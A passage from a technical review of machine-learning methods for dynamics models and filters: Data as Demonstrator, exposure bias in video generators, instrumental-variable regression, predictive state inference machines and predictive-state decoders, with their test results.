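Random systems pose a more serious problem. Talvitie had introduced a similar method, Hallucinated Replay, in 2014, and proved in the 2017 paper that its training error can be misleading. For example, a system might flip a fair coin once and then stay at heads or tails forever. A perfect model, run alongside the real system, flips its own coin, so the two disagree half the time. The method then pairs, say, the model's tails with the system's heads, which penalises the perfect model for correctly predicting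 that tails stays tails. A model trained on these pairs would learn that coins turn over by themselves. The same objection applies to any method that compares sampled rollouts with what really happened, including scheduled sampling when the network samples its outputs. Bengio and colleagues published scheduled sampling for recurrent neural networks after DaD, and Venkatraman calls the two methods very similar.

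In its inventors' tests, DaD predicts one average value instead of sampling an outcome, which weakens the objection. In a linear system with zero-mean noise, the recorded next state is on average what the true model predicts from its own rollout, so the noise makes the corrections less precise but doesn't bias them. Noise can bias the corrections in a nonlinear system. For example, if drag grows with the square of the speed, gusts increase the average drag, because the average of v² is larger than the square of the average v. The recorded speeds are then lower on average than those in a rollout of the correct drag law, and DaD would overestimate the drag.

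Talvitie proved a result in favour of this kind of training for deterministic systems. It requires the policy in the rollout to be "blind", meaning that it chooses actions without looking at the state, so that the model and the real system can execute the same sequence of actions. Under that condition, the error in predicting the next true state from the model's own state gives a tighter bound on planning error than the ordinary one-step error does. Talvitie's paper combines this training with the 2012 data-collection loop, using a separate model for each step of the rollout. If the policy makes random choices separately in the model and in the real system, the coin problem returns even when the system is deterministic.

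### Tests on pendulums, helicopters and video

Venkatraman compared DaD with one-step training using two regression methods. *Random Fourier features* turn the state into a long list of sine and cosine values and fit a linear model to them. A *random forest* averages many decision trees. The pendulum and cartpole data consisted of 1,000 simulated trajectories of 30 steps each. In the helicopter data, a controller hovered the helicopter from random starting points. The videos showed repetitive scenes and were compressed to fewer dimensions and cut into sequences of 16 to 26 frames. Venkatraman held back a random tenth of the trajectories for testing. The table gives the reduction in multi-step error relative to one-step training.

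| System | Random Fourier features | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 44.7% | not reported |
| Cartpole | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Helicopter | 42.8% | 0.33% |
| Flag (video) | 16.7% | 66.0% |
| Fireplace (video) | 12.3% | 6.23% |
| Beach (video) | 20.0% | 75.8% |
| Pumpjack (video) | 17.0% | not reported |
| Wind farm (video) | 2.57% | not reported |

DaD reduced the error in every case, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how large the error was with one-step training. On the beach video, one-step training gave a normalised error of 88.8 with the forest and 48.0 with Fourier features, and DaD reduced these to 21.5 and 38.4. The wind farm video is so cyclic that one-step training already captured most of the motion. On the fireplace video, the one-step rollout faded to the average frame about halfway through, while DaD kept the flames crisper.

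The one-step loss on the combined data rose over the first rounds and then levelled off, as expected, since DaD adds harder and partly contradictory pairs to the dataset. The multi-step error did not fall in every round, so the final validation step is necessary. The tests compared DaD only with one-step training, so they don't show whether it beats backpropagation through time.

The separate work on linear system identification shows more directly how DaD changes the model. On one dataset, from a slot car on a racetrack, a standard method found a linear model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so an error in the corresponding direction grows by about 1.2% per step, or 38-fold over 300 steps. DaD reduced the eigenvalue to 0.9986, just inside the stable range, and the prediction error at 300 steps fell from 0.541 to 0.029. In a second run of the car, where the standard method did not have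 this problem, DaD reduced the error only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the standard model was better at some shorter horizons.

### DaD inside the control loop

In 2016, Venkatraman and several co-authors put DaD inside the 2012 loop in *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control*, which became a chapter of the thesis. DaD changes how each round fits the model but not how it collects data. It replays the recorded actions through the model and pairs each predicted state and recorded action with the recorded next state. This gets more training data from each run on the real system, and those runs are the expensive part.

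Reusing the recorded actions keeps the model's predictions comparable to the recording. But a controller that reacts to the state would have chosen different actions in the predicted states, and the model may never train on those actions in those states. Talvitie describes this problem for a related method.

Venkatraman reports four tests against the 2012 loop without DaD:

- On a simulated cartpole that had to swing its pole up, DaD lowered the cost. The advantage shrank when the researchers added noise to the controls.
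- On the simulated helicopter, which started up to 10 metres from its hover point, DaD reduced the cost dramatically.
- The Erratic, a small wheeled robot, drove to a target using a precomputed sequence of commands. With no feedback to correct errors along the way, the quality of the rollout matters most, and the gains were significant. There were only three trials.
- The Baxter, a robot with a seven-jointed arm, moved the arm to a target position. DaD helped only a little.

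Venkatraman attributes the weak results on the noisy cartpole and the Baxter to actuation noise, which makes the same commands lead to different trajectories. A second explanation for the Baxter result is that the task was easy enough for the 2012 loop alone. Talvitie's analysis also implies that gains should be smaller where the system is more random.

In the helicopter test, the 2012 loop with random exploration often failed to find a stable controller, and adding DaD fixed this. But when the researchers replaced the exploration data with an equal amount of data from the current controller, DaD made no significant difference, because it could not make up for the needed states missing from the data.

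### Video generators and world models

The same problem has returned in neural networks that generate video one piece at a time, each from the frames before it. Researchers call it *exposure bias*. The standard training method, *teacher forcing*, always gives the network real earlier frames. When the network has to work from its own frames instead, colours oversaturate and details blur.

*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the network generate whole videos from its own frames during training. Its loss compares the distribution of generated videos with that of real videos, rather than matching each frame to a recorded one as DaD would. In principle, this avoids the coin problem, because a generated coin can land on tails when the recorded one shows heads, as long as both outcomes occur about as often as they should. On VBench, a set of video-quality tests, a network trained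 this way to generate frame by frame scored 84.26, while one trained with the same loss but on real earlier frames scored 78.12.

Like DaD, the method treats the model's earlier outputs as fixed inputs. It blocks gradients from flowing into earlier frames. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains this as a way to keep the long rollout tractable. Huang and colleagues accept that blocking gradients may limit what the network learns about long-range dependencies, and quality still declines in videos much longer than those in training.

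Po, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *BAgger*, keep DAgger's growing dataset but get their corrections from the network itself. They start from real frames, let the network generate until the picture degrades, and play the result backwards. The reversed clip runs from degraded frames back to real ones, so it demonstrates a recovery. Each round adds 27,000 such clips to an initial 55,000 real ones. They assume that a reversed video is still plausible, and they change the prompts to say that the motion runs in reverse. That assumption would rarely hold for a dynamics model used for control, because friction and crashes do not run backwards.

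*Beckmann World Models* (Lee, Agarwal and Suh, 2026) still uses DaD's correction. Its network predicts video of a robot from past frames and the robot's actions. In every fourth training update, the network also makes a prediction from its own generated frames, with the recorded actions as input and the recorded future as the target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these targets are not physically correct labels for the states the network has generated. On two simulated tasks, their final model had 68% and 57% less error over 64 frames than the same type of network trained with plain regression. The training method has several other components, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the correction.

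The perturbed-input training of Agrawal and colleagues also trains on examples that are not true transitions. It shifts a recorded state and action but keeps the recorded next state as the target. The shifts are small, so the targets are nearly right, and producing them requires no rollout. This training improved planning on three more simulated tasks besides the three already described.

Removing the mismatch between training and use does not remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites reports of colour shifts and blurring in video generators that already train on their own output, so some of the drift must have another cause.

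## When the state is hidden: recover a model first or learn the filter directly

The methods so far assume that the recordings contain the whole state, but often they contain only sensor readings. For instance, a photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its speed. A controller then has to estimate the state from all the readings so far, usually by *filtering*. A filter keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, and updates it with each new reading.

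The update is straightforward if the engineer knows how likely each next state is, given the current one, and how likely each reading is in each state. The filter gives more weight to states in which the new reading is likely, then moves the belief one step forward in time. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, this calculation is the Kalman filter, which tracks only a mean and a covariance.

If these probabilities are unknown, the engineer has to learn them from observations alone. *Expectation-maximization* starts with a guess at the model, works out what the hidden states probably were, refits the model to them and repeats. The likelihood of the observations never falls between rounds, but it can have many local peaks, and the procedure may stop at a low one. Sun and colleagues point out that such a local solution typically lacks the guarantee of good filtering that the model with the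 highest likelihood would have.

Spectral methods avoid this search by computing statistics, such as the covariance between past and future observations, and solving for the model by factorising a matrix. With unlimited data and a realizable problem, they find the best model. Engineers often simplify the model by lowering its rank, roughly the number of dimensions of its state, and discarding the directions with the smallest singular values, which contribute least to the statistics. *Low-Rank Spectral Learning* (Kulesza, Rao and Singh, 2014) showed that when this makes the model too small, prediction errors can be arbitrarily large even if the discarded values are arbitrarily small. It identified two causes and proved an error bound for cases where neither occurs. A follow-up, *Low-Rank Spectral Learning with Weighted Loss Functions* (2015), proved that a particular weighted loss removes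 the bad cases if the sets of statistics are large enough.

### Replacing the hidden state with predictions

Both 2016 papers describe the hidden state by what it implies about future observations. A system is *k-observable* if the probability distribution of the next k observations determines the belief about the hidden state. For the pendulum, the expected positions at the next two steps determine where it is and how fast it is moving. The *predictive state* is the expected value of the next k observations, sometimes with extra features such as their squares.

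The advantage of the predictive state is that recordings contain training targets for it, even though the hidden state was never recorded. The targets are the k observations that followed each moment. They are noisy samples of the predictive state because they show one outcome, while the predictive state is an average over possible outcomes.

Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2015), in *Supervised Learning for Dynamical System Learning*, used this to turn system identification into a series of regressions. Let Q be the expected next k observations, given the past, and P the expected next k + 1. In many models, including the Kalman filter, P = AQ for a fixed matrix A. Given A, the filter computes P from Q, then uses the new observation to correct the last k entries of P, which become the next predictive state. To predict without a new observation, it drops the first entry of P.

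### Why plain regression gives the wrong model

Regressing the recorded windows of k + 1 observations on the recorded windows of k is the obvious way to find A, but it gives a biased result. The input is noisy, and its noise is correlated with the output's because the two windows share k observations. Each of these causes bias.

For example, suppose that P and Q are single numbers, the true slope is 0.9 and Q has variance 1. The recorded input adds noise of variance 0.25, and c is the covariance between this noise and the noise in the target. With unlimited data, least squares gives the slope

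(0.9 + c) / 1.25.

If the two noises are unrelated, c is 0 and the slope is 0.72. If c is 0.25, the slope is 0.92. The slope equals the correct value, 0.9, only if c happens to be 0.225, and more data will not fix the error. The error compounds when a model applies the slope repeatedly. After ten steps, a slope of 0.9 leaves 35% of the original value, while 0.72 leaves 4%.

An *instrumental variable* is a quantity that is correlated with the input but not with the noise. Past observations qualify because they are correlated with Q but not with the noise in later readings. If a past observation has a covariance of 0.5 with Q, its covariance is also 0.5 with the noisy input and 0.45 with the noisy target. Dividing 0.45 by 0.5 gives the true slope, 0.9.

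With many variables, two-stage regression does the same job:

1. Predict each window of k observations from the observations before it.
2. Predict each window of k + 1 observations in the same way.
3. Regress the predicted longer windows on the predicted shorter ones. The coefficients form A.

The predictions in steps 1 and 2 contain only what can be explained by past observations, so they leave out the troublesome noise. Hefny and colleagues allow any regression method in these steps, including nonlinear ones, as long as it converges to the true expected values. Past observations must also be informative about every direction of the predictive state.

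### Two-stage regression on streaming data

The batch method has to store the whole dataset, which is impractical for a robot whose sensors run all day. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore replaced the regressions with two no-regret learners. The first learner predicts the next k observations from the past k, and the algorithm keeps a running average of this learner's models. The second learner takes the averaged model's predictions as inputs and the recorded windows of k + 1 observations as targets. The running average of its models is the estimate of A.

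The main theorem shows that the averaged estimate converges to the batch solution. Low regret for each learner separately doesn't guarantee this, because the second learner trains on the first one's output while the first is still learning. The theorem assumes that each set of past window, input and target is drawn independently from one distribution, and that the past windows vary in every direction.

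The independence assumption is doubtful for consecutive observations, because with k = 5, two successive windows share four of their five observations. For the batch method, Hefny and colleagues note that dependence slows convergence in proportion to the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the system's state to stop depending on its earlier state. A similar slowdown seems plausible for the online method, but the 2016 theorem does not cover it.

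Venkatraman and colleagues tested the method on four systems: the Mackey-Glass series, a standard benchmark generated by a delay equation; the simulated helicopter; an expert's take-offs in a flight simulator; and a real robot arm fitting a battery pack to a power drill. Batch instrumental regression consistently filtered better than batch least squares, and the online version beat online least squares in most cases.

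They tried four online learners. Follow the Regularized Leader converged fastest, but it keeps all the data and in effect reruns the batch method at every step. Online Newton Step also generally converged fast, but it needs more computation and was hard to tune on the drill data. Two versions of online gradient descent performed well while storing only the latest data point.

They also ran an economics example that predicts wages from years of education, with distance to the nearest four-year college as the instrument. The batch coefficient was 0.688, and the four online learners gave values from 0.688 to 0.698, which confirms that the online method reproduces the batch answer. The example doesn't test the method's assumption that distance affects wages only through education.

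Later work has added convergence rates. Della Vecchia and Basu (2025), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, bounded the total squared difference between the learner's predictions and those of the true coefficients. This total grows at most as the square of log T after T samples, so the average difference goes to zero. Chen, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Instrumental Variable Regression with Streaming Data*, avoided matrix inversions and proved that the expected squared error in the coefficients shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Both analyses assume independent samples, but each sample in a robot's data stream depends on the one before it. Chen and colleagues left such streams to future work.

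### A better filter than the batch solution

On the take-off data, three of the four online learners had a lower filtering error than batch instrumental regression, although in theory they should converge to it. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that instrumental regression minimises single-step prediction error, not filtering error. It recovers the right model if the system is linear, but take-off is nonlinear, so another linear model may filter better.

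In the scalar example, the slope 0.9 is right for the exact predictive state. But if the filter's estimate of that state has independent errors of variance 0.25, the slope 0.72 gives the lowest squared error in the next prediction. When the model is wrong, the filter never gets an exact state, which is a reason to train it on the estimates it will receive.

### Predictive state inference machines

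Sun and colleagues learn the filter directly with a *predictive state inference machine* (PSIM), a single function that takes the current predictive state and the new observation and returns the next predictive state. Training needs no hidden states because the target is the recorded window of the next k observations.

Hefny and colleagues had considered learning this combined function in a footnote, but objected that it is nonlinear for common models. The objection is serious if the learner can only fit linear functions, but PSIM can use any regression method. Sun and colleagues also showed that a linear function is enough for a Kalman filter whose covariance has settled to a constant.

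The filter's outputs become its later inputs, so ordinary training would have the same problem as behaviour cloning. One solution is *forward training*, which learns a separate filter for each time step:

1. Use the average of the first windows in all recordings as the initial predictive state.
2. Train the first filter to predict the next window from this state and the first observation.
3. Run it on every recording, and use its outputs as inputs for training the second filter.
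4. Continue in this way to the last time step.

Forward training recovers the exact predictive states if the problem is realizable, the recordings are unlimited and the regression is perfect. In the agnostic case, its average filtering error equals the average, over all steps, of the lowest error the class could reach given the inputs from the earlier filters. With a fixed number of recordings, the part of the bound due to limited data grows roughly with the square root of the recordings' length.

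But each filter gets only one training example per recording, and no filter exists for time steps beyond the end of the training data. DAgger training instead learns one filter for all time steps. It works in the same rounds as Data as Demonstrator, except that each training input combines a predictive state from the current filter with the new observation, and the target is the recorded window that followed.

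The guarantee also has the same form. With unlimited recordings, at least one filter in the sequence, running on its own outputs, has an error of at most the average regret plus the lowest error of any single filter on the combined data. With finite data, the bound has another term, which shrinks as the numbers of recordings and rounds grow.

The coin objection to Data as Demonstrator is weaker for PSIM, which receives the recorded observation at every step. That observation can show which way the coin landed, and PSIM predicts an average instead of sampling an outcome.

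### How PSIM compared with the alternatives

Sun and colleagues tested PSIM on the drill recordings, motion-capture data of three people walking, and two videos. The table gives the squared error in predicting the next observation. N4SID is a standard spectral method for linear systems. Both PSIM columns use DAgger training.

| Data | N4SID | Instrumental regression | PSIM, linear | PSIM, random Fourier features |
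|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill assembly | 2.87 | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| Motion capture | 7.86 | 6.88 | 5.75 | 5.41 |
| Beach video | 231 | 213 | 164 | 131 |
| Flag video | 3,380 | 3,380 | 1,280 | 1,240 |

The linear PSIM beat instrumental regression in every test, by 10% on the drill and 23% on the beach, so the improvement does not come only from nonlinear features. On the flag video, the two older methods hardly worked, with an error equal to 91% of the signal's average power. Extending the predictive state from one predicted observation to five also reduced PSIM's error, by 5% on the drill and 32% on the beach.

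The filtering error is differentiable for these models, so backpropagation through time can also minimise it directly. From a random start, this gave the linear filter errors of 2.54 on the drill, 9.94 on motion capture and 269 on the beach, all worse than with DAgger training. It came close to the DAgger result only on the flag, with 1,310. Starting from the DAgger solution, backpropagation improved the drill error from 2.15 to 2.09 and the beach error by less than 0.1%. Local optima are a likely reason for the poor results from random starts. A recurrent neural network had an error of 1.99 on the drill, better than the linear PSIM but not the nonlinear one. It did much worse on the other two datasets tested, with errors of 9.6 and 346.

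In a test on a synthetic linear system, predictive states kept the model's input small. The system's state had three dimensions and its observations two, and two future observations were enough to determine the belief. PSIM therefore needed six input numbers, four for the predictive state and two for the new observation. *Autoregressive* models, which predict directly from a fixed number of past observations, did badly with 5, 10 or 20 of them, and the version with 35 needed 70 input numbers. DAgger training did much better than forward training when there were few recordings, but forward training was slightly better when there were plenty.

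### Where PSIM does not apply

These results favour PSIM when the aim is to filter data from a system like the one in the recordings. A controller, however, has to compare different actions, and PSIM as published has no control inputs. In the drill data, the robot's control policy was hidden, so the filter had to learn it as part of the dynamics. If an engineer changed that policy, the filter would be predicting a different system, which is the shift that the 2012 method was designed to handle. *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems* (2017) extends two-stage regression to systems with control inputs.

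PSIM also relies on k-observability. If a short window of future observations cannot distinguish two hidden states, neither can the predictive state. The abstract of Venkatraman's thesis describes PSIM's training as "without local optima", but Sun and colleagues say that the problem is non-convex and that DAgger may not find the global optimum. The guarantee bounds the error of the filter that DAgger finds, but a better filter may exist.

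### Adding hints about physical quantities

A predictive state consists of expected sensor readings, but an engineer may want to know something else, such as the mass of an object a robot is holding. In *Inference Machines for Nonparametric Filter Learning* (2016), Venkatraman, Sun and colleagues extended PSIM with *hints*, quantities that are available during training but not when the filter is in use. For example, a motion-capture room can supply a drone's true tilt during training, but motion capture is unavailable when the drone later flies outdoors. The filter learns to predict the hint along with the next observations, a separate regression then extracts the hint from the predictive state, and the DAgger guarantee still holds.

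Two filters tracked a simulated pendulum while observing only the horizontal position of its weight. One tracked just the hint, while PSIM with hints also tracked predictions of the next k observations. When the hint was the full state, angle and speed, their errors were similar, at 0.58 and 0.55. When the hint was the angle alone, the simpler filter had an error of 1.43. PSIM's error was 1.27 with k = 5 and 0.76 with k = 20, so with enough predicted observations it largely made up for the missing speed.

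With the full state as the hint, both filters also beat an *unscented Kalman filter*, a Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. It had an error of 1.22 even though it used the exact equations of the simulation. Its error varied widely between runs and was largest when its initial belief was far off. Unlike the learned filters, it also approximates every belief as Gaussian.

The method also worked on real robots, though the margins were smaller. PSIM with hints estimated the tilt of a hovering quadrotor in wind with an error of 0.0136, against 0.0167 for a filter that experts had tuned by hand, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs. The simpler learned filter did worse than the hand-tuned one, with an error of 0.037. When a robot arm lifted objects of 45 to 355 grams, PSIM estimated their mass with an average error of 33 grams, compared with 43 grams for a model that used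 only the last five observations.

### Predictive-state decoders

A *recurrent neural network* also updates an internal state with each observation, but ordinary training does not say what that state should represent. It only penalises errors in the network's final task, such as choosing actions. Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, added PSIM's loss as a second objective. A small linear decoder predicts the next k observations from the internal state, and training minimises

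task loss + λ × decoder's prediction error,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The internal state can still hold other information that the task needs. The network trains by backpropagation through time, however, so PSIM's DAgger guarantee no longer applies.

They tested the decoders on filtering, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In an imitation task, a network had to balance a cartpole from positions alone, while the expert it imitated also had the speeds. The decoder raised the reward by 73% with LSTMs and by 42% with GRUs, two common types of recurrent unit. In reinforcement learning, it raised the average reward by a statistically significant 6% to 15% in each of five tests with simulated swimming, running, hopping and walking robots. With the most basic recurrent unit, it made no difference on an inverted pendulum.

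The gains depend on tuning. For every k tested, some values of λ made the network with a decoder worse than the one without. The reinforcement learning tests used eight values of λ, which gave the decoder version more chances to find a good setting than the plain network had.
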